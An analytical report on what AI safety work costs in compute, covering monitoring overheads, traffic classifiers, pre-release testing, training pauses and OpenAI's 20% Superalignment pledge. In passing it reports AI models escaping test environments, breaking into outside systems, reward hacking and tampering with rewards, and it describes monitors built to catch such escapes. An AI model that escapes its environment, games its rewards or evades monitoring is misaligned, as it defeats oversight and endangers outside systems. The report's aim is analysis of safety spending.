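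Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar system built that summer, a classifier that checks whether a model is trying to break out of a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also adapted it for reinforcement learning, taking care not to reward the model for evading it, and began monitoring most other internal use of its agents after the fact. The company did not report the overhead of any of these measures, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's estimate.

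### Classifiers on customer traffic

Anthropic has published more about the classifiers that screen its released models' traffic for prohibited material, such as help with weapons. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that they added 23.7% to inference compute. The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), described a version that added about 1%.

The cost fell because the company stopped giving every exchange the full treatment. The 2025 design ran separate classifier models over all the traffic. The later one screens everything with a very cheap detector that draws on the main model's internal activity, and calls in a full classifier only when an exchange looks suspicious. If a is the cost of the screen, b the cost of the full classifier and p the share of traffic that goes on to it, all measured against the compute being watched, the overhead is

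$$a + p\,b$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose that screening all traffic adds 0.5% overhead and running the full classifier on all of it would add 25%. If the screen sends only 2% of traffic to the full classifier, the total overhead is 1%. The saving depends on keeping that share small, so a screen that raises many false alarms would eliminate most of the saving.

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that classifiers accounted for close to 5% of total inference costs for some models in service. Amodei didn't identify the models or the version of the classifiers. The essay appeared in the same month as the paper on the design that needs less compute, so some of Anthropic's models may still have been running older classifiers.

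These figures are also relative to different totals. Amodei's 5% is a share of all inference costs, including the classifiers, whereas the other figures are overheads relative to the compute being monitored. The table converts between the two.

| System | What it watches | Overhead on watched compute | Share of the combined compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Customer traffic | 24% | 19% |
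| Anthropic's classifiers, January 2026 design | Customer traffic | 1% | 1% |
| Amodei's figure, January 2026 | Some models in service | 5.3% | 5% |
| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | Research runs with tools | 20% | 17% |

Epoch AI's breakdown put Anthropic's inference bill for 2025 at $2.7 billion. Classifiers on every model would have cost $27 million at 1% of that bill, or $135 million at 5%. The 2025 design would have cost about $520 million if Anthropic had run it on all its traffic. Anthropic's disclosed safety share of about 6% excludes spending on classifiers.

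OpenAI's monitoring also begins with a low-compute screen, but its overhead is 20 times that of Anthropic's newer classifiers. The most likely reason is that the two systems look for different things. Anthropic's classifiers check short customer exchanges for a few kinds of forbidden content. OpenAI's investigators have to work out what a model was trying to do over a long series of actions, and a model being trained on difficult computer tasks probably takes more actions that look suspicious. Anthropic has also had longer to reduce its overhead, since its newer design came a year after its first, while OpenAI gave its estimate within weeks of expanding its system.

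Classifiers also inconvenience customers when they block harmless requests. MINT Research reports that Anthropic expected the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Opus 5 to intervene 85% less often than those on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic can pass a flagged request to the older Opus 4.8, so the customer may get a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Part of the expected drop in interventions comes from looser rules on what the model may help with, and the 85% figure doesn't show how many interventions were mistakes.

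### Testing before release

The compute for testing a finished model is much cheaper. According to MINT Research's summary of the Opus 5 technical report, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried Opus 5 on three simulated computer networks before its release, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. At Anthropic's list prices, 100 million tokens cost $500 if the model only reads them and $2,500 if it writes them all. The real cost was probably near the bottom of that range, because a model working through a long task mostly rereads what came before.

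The institute made ten attempts on one of the networks. If it made ten on each of the three, the attempts cost between $15,000 and $75,000 in total. Anthropic spent about $107 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or $74,000 a minute, so even the higher figure equals about one minute of that spending.

Tests of general ability can be cheaper still. ARC Prize, a non-profit that sets reasoning puzzles for AI, paid $2.06 a task to run Opus 5 on its ARC-AGI-2 test. Anthropic's audit of the model's behaviour was larger, at roughly 3,200 sessions. In each session, an investigator model put Opus 5 through a scenario, sometimes simulating users and tools, and Claude Mythos 5 judged the results. Anthropic gave no token count, but if the models in each session used a million tokens in total at Opus 5's prices, the audit would have cost between $16,000 and $80,000.

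People probably cost more than compute in this audit, which drew on about 1,600 scenarios, most of them handwritten. Assuming each scenario took an hour to write, at a full cost of $200 an hour, the set would have cost $320,000. That is four times the upper estimate for the compute, although Anthropic can reuse the scenarios on later models. Neither Anthropic nor the institute has published how many hours experts spent on Opus 5.

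Those hours have probably risen since. After three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems from an outside company's test environment, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened cybersecurity safeguards to follow stricter practices. Testers should check the isolation of the environment before every evaluation, and have the model itself look for weaknesses in it under close human supervision. They should also confirm that each challenge has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it outside the permitted area. Most of these checks need skilled people, whereas running a test twice needs only more compute.

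Time also limits testing. ARC Prize ran Opus 5 only at its "high" effort setting and did not test the maximum setting because the testing window was short. A longer window would have used almost none of Anthropic's compute, but it might have delayed the release.

Outside evaluators have little funding compared with the companies they test. In 2023 the British government gave the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute an initial £100 million, then worth about $125 million. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure every 28 hours in the third quarter of 2026. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, announced about $17 million in funding through The Audacious Project in 2024. Neither sum is an annual budget, and both organisations also do research, so these figures can't be used to calculate a cost per test.

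Investigating a failure can cost far more than testing for one. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on compute alone to investigate the Hugging Face incident. That would pay for 50 to 200 sets of the British network tests, even at the highest price. But the estimate comes from outsiders, and the true total is unknown.

### What the companies stopped

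None of these sums includes work that companies delayed for safety reasons. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had halted training for such reasons. According to Forlini, the pause OpenAI announced in August was the first time it had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time.

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited and more secure way of running code, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could restart. Separately, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened the research environments and extended the monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations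 continued, as did product work.

The two-week pause was over by August 18, but OpenAI's biggest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. The Astra workloads had to move to environments that met a stricter security standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so capabilities work was delayed more.

Training stopped again the next month. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traces this pause to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on October 23 that it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access. The overhaul also had running costs. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and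 testing, and "high-compute red-teaming", in which the company had its strongest models look for ways out of those environments. Models that train offline presumably also need local substitutes for websites and online tools, which engineers have to build and maintain.

Anthropic lost time in several ways, some of them before that summer's incidents. The table sets its interruptions beside OpenAI's.

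| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning of Mythos Preview, which went back to an earlier state | Three days of training lost, February |
| Anthropic | All changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | About a month, from April |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on August 31 |
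| OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | From July, restored one workload at a time |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 |
| OpenAI | Training of the most capable models, after the September incident | Resumed by October 23 |

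### Putting a price on delay

A pause leaves chips idle, and the company usually has to pay for them anyway. The cost depends on the annual compute bill (C), the length of the pause in days (d), the share of compute that stopped (s), and the fraction of the stopped capacity that the company put to equally valuable use (r):

$$\text{cost of idle chips} = C \times \frac{d}{365} \times s \times (1-r)$$

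At $50 billion a year, OpenAI's compute bill for two weeks is $1.9 billion. If the August pause stopped 5% of its compute and the company reassigned four-fifths of those chips, the idle time cost $19 million. If the pause stopped 30% and all of those chips stood idle, it cost $575 million. OpenAI has disclosed neither the share that stopped nor what the chips did in the meantime, so outsiders can't narrow the range much. The smaller runs and evaluations that continued probably used some of the spare capacity, which suggests a cost below the top of the range.

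The cost of idle chips also depends on what the company pays for them. An idle hour on the expensive short-term capacity that Anthropic bought in the third quarter would have wasted more money than an idle hour on chips it had contracted for years ahead.

Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning after noticing that the model was earning rewards without doing the task properly. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many chips the run used. If it used 20,000 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each, the discarded compute would have cost $2.9 million.

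The cost of lost time is harder to estimate than the cost of idle chips. A delayed model starts earning revenue later, but the old model stays on sale in the meantime, so the company loses only the extra profit the new one would have made. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* reports that GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for about four months, which was too short for its gross profit to cover what the company had spent on research and development in the four months before launch. For a model with the same lifespan and a fixed release date for its successor, a two-week delay removes about 12% of the time it has to recover its costs. If the successor is also delayed by two weeks, the model keeps its full four months and the cost shifts to later models.

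A developer that delays a model can also lose customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to show concern for safety without slowing so much that customers leave for a more capable rival. Epoch AI points out that a launch also helps a developer attract customers and raise money for future models, even when the model itself loses money. A late launch delays those benefits. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, which may have reduced the competitive disadvantage to each, but neither had any assurance that the other would pause for as long.

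The cost of moving staff is easier to estimate. From early April, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved temporarily from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. If the 150 engineers were away for ten weeks on average, that comes to about 29 person-years, or $14 million at an assumed $500,000 per person-year. Anthropic would have paid those salaries anyway, so the real loss is the value of the features its engineers didn't build.

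Some of the lost time produced benefits that offset part of the loss. During the month-long freeze on changes, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its reinforcement learning tasks. Some rewarded cheating, while others were broken or wrongly set up. Fixing a broken task makes training more productive as well as safer.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that suggests what the clean-up may have prevented. Its researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, that model was willing to attack outside systems and tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The clean-up did not solve the problem, since Anthropic's production models still broke into real systems during tests that year. But if it prevented even one more event on the scale of the Hugging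 Face incident, investigating that event alone might have cost as much as the engineers' time.

No company has published a total for these costs. OpenAI writes that the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Ordinary accounts would not show the total, because a cloud bill is the same whether the chips are training a model or idle. There is also no record of when the delayed models would otherwise have come out, or how much they would have earned.

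A company may not know the cost of a pause in advance. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a developer should get enough time to meet a safety standard instead of stopping for a fixed period, according to The Next Web. A company that followed that rule could budget for a monitor, but it would learn the cost of a pause only when its models met the standard. Outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose and when. On August 31, Anthropic described its February rollback and April freeze, after it had already told the public that it saw no need to slow down.

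## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new research team and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to the problem the team would study. This is OpenAI's best-known safety figure, and unlike training accounts and monitoring overheads, it describes compute the developer had yet to use.

The problem was how to make superintelligent AI, or systems much smarter than people, follow human intentions. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They argued that RLHF would not be enough for such systems, because people can't reliably rate the answers of a model much smarter than they are. They hoped to solve the core technical problems within the same four years.

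Their plan explains why a safety team might want so much compute. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, about as capable as a human one, and then run it at vast scale. To do this, the team would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems and automate the search for bad behaviour and its causes inside a model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods could detect them.

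### What the wording covered

The announcement describes the recipient of the compute in two ways. The opening paragraph introduces the team and dedicates the 20% "to this effort", so a quick reader would assume that the team was getting the whole 20%. Further down, the compute is for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI calls the team its chief research bet on that problem but expects many other teams to contribute, so on this second wording it promised the team itself no particular amount.

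In the longer passage, OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation, so compute for filtering ChatGPT's answers would not naturally count towards the 20%.

OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023. The announcement doesn't give the total amount secured or specify whether "secured" included capacity on order or only chips already running.

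People soon stopped including the qualification. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post described the promise as 20% of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". A reader could easily take that to include all the compute the company would buy by 2027.

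The announcement was also a job advertisement, and it ended with an appeal to machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment. The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's compute gave them a good reason to apply, so OpenAI had an incentive to present the number in its most impressive form, whatever it planned to allocate.

### What the 20% could amount to

The people who were supposed to use the compute didn't know how much to expect. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, Fortune, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said there were never clear metrics for the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

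The first two readings differ because "compute" can mean either a rate of supply or a fixed quantity. Let S be the amount of computing that OpenAI's July 2023 chips could do in a year. Over four years those chips could supply 4S, and 20% of that is 0.8S, or 0.2S a year. If the promise covered only one year's supply, 20% of it is 0.2S, or 0.05S a year when spread over four years.

Either amount's share of OpenAI's compute depends on how fast the company's total use grows. If total use triples every year, which is about how fast OpenAI's compute spending has grown, the company uses S, 3S, 9S and 27S in the four years, or 40S altogether.

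| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, including new chips | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of S every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| A twentieth of S every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of S for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The promise's wording doesn't support the reading in the top row, though many people understood it that way in 2023. That reading would have required ten times as much compute as the one in the second row and 40 times as much as the one in the third.

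For any yearly growth factor g, the more generous of the two literal readings comes to this share of the four-year total:

$$\frac{0.8}{1+g+g^2+g^3}$$

The less generous figure is a quarter of that. If compute only doubled each year, the two shares would be 5.3% and 1.3%; if it quadrupled, 0.9% and 0.2%. At any of these rates, OpenAI promised about a twentieth of its computing power or less, though the promise sounded like a fifth.

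Scaling OpenAI's reported cloud bills for 2024 and 2025 back to the first year of the promise, again assuming threefold growth, puts S at roughly $3 billion to $4 billion. The promise would then have been worth $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion over four years on the more generous literal reading, and $600 million to $800 million on the less generous one. A fifth of all OpenAI's compute over those four years would have cost $24 billion to $32 billion.

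The promise also had no schedule. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI's compute may be so large by then that the company could meet the whole commitment in the final year with 3% of that year's total, or 0.7% on the less generous reading. The team planned to use vast amounts of compute only once it had an automated researcher to run, which is a reason to wait. But OpenAI also wanted the problem solved within those four years, and compute that arrives in the last few months is of little use for inventing the methods the automated researcher depends on.

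### What the team received

The team lasted about ten months. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that its allocation never came close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity for new projects between quarterly budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

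In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful AI model supervised a more powerful one. But according to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

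Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortages began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. A sixth source said that the team had been short of compute since its first days. If the five are right, OpenAI may have meant to keep its promise until the crisis changed who had influence, but the sixth source's account implies that the company announced the 20% without ever setting the compute aside.

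People close to the team would have known what it requested and how OpenAI responded, and the sources agreed on both. They were less likely to know OpenAI's total compute or how much other teams used for related work. Kahn published no budgets or usage records that would settle the amount.

The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but their anonymity still weakens the evidence. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back vested shares from former staff who criticised it, though Altman said that OpenAI had never done so and was changing the agreements. Some of the sources may have resented the way the company treated the team, but the risk of losing their jobs or shares gave them a strong reason to keep quiet. They also disagreed about when the problem began, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had rehearsed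 their complaint.

A team of 25 may not have been able to use a fifth of OpenAI's compute in its first year. At the estimated value of S, that share would have been worth $600 million to $800 million, or $24 million to $32 million per person. This would justify starting with a smaller budget and increasing it as projects grew, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI turned down requests for specific projects when the team was still far below 20%.

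After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model. According to Kahn, their approach emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work for future ones. Someone who held that view could refuse the team's requests in good faith. That priority would still be a change from July 2023, when OpenAI described aligning future systems as important enough to justify a fifth of the compute it had.

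### The 1% to 2% figure

A New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 included a numerical estimate of the team's share. daily.dev's brief summary of the investigation, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, puts the share at 1% to 2% but doesn't say who supplied the figure or which compute total it is a percentage of. The New Yorker and Fortune may have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports can't be treated as independent measurements.

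The conclusion could change depending on which total is used to measure the team's share. If the team received 1% to 2% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it got between a twentieth and a tenth of what the more generous literal reading of the promise required in the first year, or between a fifth and two-fifths of what the less generous reading required.

If the 1% to 2% figure is a share of everything OpenAI was running when the team closed, the team got more compute. If OpenAI's compute tripled each year at a steady rate, it would have been about 2.6 times as large in May 2024 as in July 2023, and 1% to 2% of it would equal 2.6% to 5.2% of the July 2023 base. The upper end would just meet a promise of 5% a year but would still be far below 20%, which is consistent with what Kahn's sources said.

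The 1% to 2% is also close to the table's 2% for a fifth of S every year, but only by coincidence. The table's 2% is an average over four years of rapid growth, while the team existed only in the first year, when that reading of the promise required 20%. A share of 1% to 2% would not prove that OpenAI broke its promise if it had always meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. However, a company with that plan would have had little reason to close the team in the first year.

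Between 1% and 2% of S is $30 million to $80 million a year, or $1.2 million to $3.2 million for each of the 25 people. An academic group would consider that a very large budget. The team's complaint makes sense only relative to OpenAI's budget and the size of the experiments it had announced.

### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Some former staff have since testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another cofounder of OpenAI, brought against the company over its turn towards profit. The trial began in Oakland in spring 2026. According to the news site NeuronFeed, Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who left in 2024, testified that OpenAI was "very research-focused" at first and became more focused on products over time. She also said that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model.

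Campbell gave this testimony by name, and it supports the view that products gained priority over safety research. But it concerns the company's culture and release procedures, so it doesn't help estimate the Superalignment team's compute.

The verdict in Musk's lawsuit doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its compute promise either, because the jury could reject his central claim without deciding that question. Musk claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft had in effect tried to "steal a charity", which Altman rejected on the witness stand, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk announced plans to appeal.

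### How OpenAI described the promise in 2024

OpenAI did respond when politicians asked about the commitment. On July 22, 2024, Brian Schatz and four other senators sent Altman a letter with twelve questions about safety and employment practices (U.S. Senate, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and they asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

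Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company continued to uphold the commitment, which meant OpenAI did not have to give a percentage. In his letter, Kwon described the promise as dedicating at least 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured to AI safety over a multi-year period. He added that OpenAI had always intended it for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. On August 1, Altman posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV. He referred to "the computing resources", without limiting them to those secured by July 2023.

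OpenAI had some basis for saying that the promise was never for one team, since it wrote in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. Someone who read only the opening paragraph would not have understood the promise that way, but the passage about many teams was public from the first day.

The change of purpose is harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence and described its work on the safety of current models as separate. In 2024 it said the compute was for AI safety in general. Kwon may only have been following the wording of the senators, who had used that broader phrase in their question. But the broader description lets OpenAI count work it was already doing and would have done without any promise.

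### Safety work outside the team

OpenAI had a lot of such work to count. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which OpenAI published nine months after the Superalignment team closed, lists a preparedness team that forecasts dangerous abilities, research teams for safety and alignment, and platform safety teams that monitor how people use the models and act against abuse. An internal advisory group reviews risks, and a board committee can delay a major release. Outside experts and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes also tested some models.

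Under the rules in force at the time, OpenAI could not release a model that it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards, and it had to stop developing one rated above "high". Such a rule could cost the company a lot in delays and lost sales while using hardly any compute.

The same is true of much of the list. Writing policies, sitting on committees and investigating abusive accounts take mostly staff time, and testing a finished model uses little compute next to a developer's total. OpenAI could have done a lot of useful safety work in 2023 and 2024 while using well under 20% of its compute. Safety training and automated screening of customer traffic can use a lot of compute, so they were the most likely ways to reach 20%. The 2025 update gives no compute figures for any of this work and does not mention the 20% promise.

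By August 2026, OpenAI's expanded monitoring used compute on the necessary scale. OpenAI also described training its reward models to detect unsafe behaviour, teaching models to be more honest about their actions and limits, and applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning. It did not give a company-wide total for safety compute.

Monitoring alone could fulfil the promise as OpenAI described it in 2024. The monitoring system expanded near the start of the fourth year. Assuming threefold growth, the literal commitment equals 0.7% of that year's compute on the less generous reading and 3% on the more generous one. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds a 20% overhead, so monitoring 5% of its other compute for a year would be enough for the first reading, and monitoring about 15% would be enough for the second. The actual coverage is unknown, but neither level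 seems far-fetched.

Whether the same compute would fulfil the promise of July 2023 depends on what work the promise covered. One reason to count it is that OpenAI's automated investigators are AI systems that help to evaluate other AI systems. Building such systems was the first item in the Superalignment plan, and the announcement covered taking new methods all the way to deployment. But the investigators are meant to catch misbehaviour by OpenAI's current models, and the company needs them to continue training safely. The Superalignment team had asked for compute to invent methods for models that did not yet exist. Monitoring current models in the fourth year can't replace the experiments that the team was unable to run in the first year.

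## Anthropic's 6% disclosure and the problem of classifying compute

Three years after OpenAI's 20% pledge, Anthropic published a measurement of compute it had already used. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, says the public should be able to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides up its compute. On the third measure, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20 went to safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

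Days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic offered the measurements as tools for that purpose. It published its own numbers as a snapshot and said it would expect them to shift if developers did coordinate. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as writing that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

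### What 6% of research compute amounts to

Converting the 6% into dollars or a share of all compute requires an estimate of how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research. Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025 implies 60%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper from Texas A&M University, cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure may overstate research's share, because some of the spending may have gone to serving free users or the company's own staff.

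Anthropic spent about $750 million a week on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If research accounted for 60% to 73% of that spending, safety research cost $27 million to $33 million in the measured week and made up 3.6% to 4.4% of all compute. The dollar amounts are probably a little high, because spending was rising and the measured week came early in the quarter.

At $27 million a week, Anthropic's safety research would use as much compute in three weeks as OpenAI's Superalignment team had in a year, by the highest estimate. The comparison is loose because it sets a whole company in 2026 against one team in 2023 and 2024, and the difference mostly reflects how much budgets grew in between.

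### The disputed 12%

Anthropic published a figure of about 12% alongside the 6%, and press accounts disagree about what it measures. According to IT之家, safety research used about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research, meaning research that AI systems carry out themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports instead that AI-driven research of all kinds, not only safety, used about 12% of Anthropic's total research compute.

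Each reading is arithmetically possible. For example, if AI-driven research used a quarter of research compute, safety could have been 12% of that quarter and 4% of the rest, which makes 6% overall.

Other details in the two articles favour the EconoTimes reading. EconoTimes mentions two policies that Anthropic discussed: reserving resources for safety work, and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Applying both would require knowing safety's share and the agents' share, and on this reading Anthropic gave a number for each. The 12% would also fit Anthropic's finding that Claude led about 26% of its AI research work in August. Large training runs use a lot of compute per decision, so AI could easily lead a quarter of the work while using an eighth of the compute. However, IT之家's report is much fuller and came out within a day of the announcement, while EconoTimes published a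 short item five weeks later.

The evidence leans towards EconoTimes without settling the matter. On neither reading did safety receive 12% of Anthropic's research compute.

### What Anthropic left out

IT之家 reports that Anthropic called the 6% a conservative estimate because it excludes work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the separate compute that runs the company's safety classifiers.

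Anthropic's 6% leaves out dual-purpose work, which could make a large difference. If such work took another 10% of research compute, counting all of it as safety would have raised the figure to 16%. Ouyang and colleagues' 1.8% for InstructGPT included such work. Anthropic probably now excludes much of the training that makes Claude honest and gets it to follow instructions, because customers want those qualities too.

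The classifiers matter less. They used between 1% and 5% of Anthropic's inference compute in early 2026, depending on the design. Counting them with safety research would bring the total to between 4% and 6% of all the company's compute.

Anthropic also monitors its own AI agents, but it is unclear how it classified the compute this uses. In August, the system that checks agents' actions before they run examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. The system that reviews finished work flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes the 50 or so most urgent to people. OpenAI estimates a 20% overhead for its own monitoring, so Anthropic's could also use a substantial amount of compute. IT之家's account of the exclusions mentions only the classifiers, so Anthropic may have counted agent monitoring as safety research, as ordinary research or as neither.

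Calling the 6% figure "conservative" is fair if it covers purely safety work. But Anthropic decided which projects qualified, and safety research is often useful for other things. For example, a method for finding out why a model fails can also help developers improve the model. If some of the counted projects had such uses, a stricter classification would put the figure below 6%.

### Whether safety research needs less compute

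Anthropic also argued that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the compute share understates the company's effort. The audit of Claude Opus 5 supports part of this, since it probably cost more in staff time than in compute. Researchers who study a model's internals can often use one that someone else has already paid to train.

However, a team that uses little compute may still need more. Anthropic says in its securities filing, as quoted by Gan, that demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity. When chips are scarce, each team's share depends on what managers approve as well as on what researchers could use. A count of GPU-hours at OpenAI in early 2024 would have shown the Superalignment team's small share, but not the requests that, according to Kahn, OpenAI's leaders refused.

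The argument also gets weaker as AI takes over more of the research. A human safety team can run only as many experiments as it has time to design and read, a limit that doesn't apply to a team of AI agents like the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI planned in 2023. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research work in February 2026 and about 26% in August. If safety research is automated at a similar pace, the amount of compute it can make good use of should rise quickly, and a share that was adequate in July may soon be too small. Anthropic could help show whether 6% was all that safety researchers needed or the result of rationing by publishing the share of their compute requests that it turned down.

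### One week in July

A single week may be unrepresentative because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a company's research uses 100 units of compute a week, of which safety experiments use 6 and one large training run uses 40. If the run ends and the company uses those chips to serve customers for a week, research falls to 60 units and safety's share rises from 6% to 10%, even though safety experiments still use 6 units.

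Anthropic's staff moves and training pauses that year could also have raised or lowered the share. The company chose the week and published the result two months later, while it was asking other developers to accept limits. These facts are no reason to think it picked a flattering week, but publishing the share regularly would remove that doubt.

The figure will also go out of date quickly. If research compute grows as fast as Anthropic's total compute spending and safety research keeps using the same amount as in July, safety's share of research compute will fall to 3% by January 2027.

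### Deciding what counts as capabilities work

Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. The same chip can run a safety experiment in the morning and a customer's request in the afternoon. Gan notes, drawing on earlier research, that cloud providers can see whether a job is training or inference, but that telling safety research from capabilities research is harder. Anthropic is right that the quantity of compute is easy to verify, but calculating the share used for safety also requires a judgement about what the compute was for.

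Most recent work on definitions asks what counts as capabilities work, rather than what counts as safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that a law or voluntary commitment could use to limit the compute used to make AI more capable. They set three tests. First, cutting the compute used for activities inside the definition should substantially slow AI progress. Second, this should hold even if companies rename or rearrange their work to avoid the limit. Third, the definition should be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how it applies, even where they disagree about how much a given activity contributes to progress.

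Westover and Sheffield point out that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, passes all three tests. They reject it because companies need to be able to spend their remaining compute on safety. They also think companies should be able to keep offering their models to outsiders, since this spreads power and information about what the models can do. They therefore make exceptions, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If these exceptions prove too hard to judge, they would drop one or both and count that work as capabilities work too.

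They apply the same caution to borderline cases. They consider it much more acceptable to count a harmless project as capabilities work than to let a project that speeds up AI progress escape the definition. This makes sense for a limit. If an auditor wrongly classes a safety project as capabilities work, the company has to find room for it under the cap, but the opposite mistake stops the cap from working and teaches every company that it can avoid the cap by labeling capabilities work as safety.

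The same preference makes the definition a poor measure of how much a company does for safety. The definition counts every doubtful case as capabilities work, so the resulting safety share is a minimum. Anthropic also excluded dual-purpose work from its 6% figure, which makes that figure closer to a minimum than to a full account of the company's safety work.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, since misplacing them barely changes the capabilities total. It can change the safety total much more. If 6% of research compute is safety work and 94% is capabilities work, moving projects worth 1% of that compute from one heading to the other changes the capabilities total by about a hundredth and the safety total by a sixth. That error would hardly matter to someone enforcing a cap, but it could make a developer look markedly more or less responsible.

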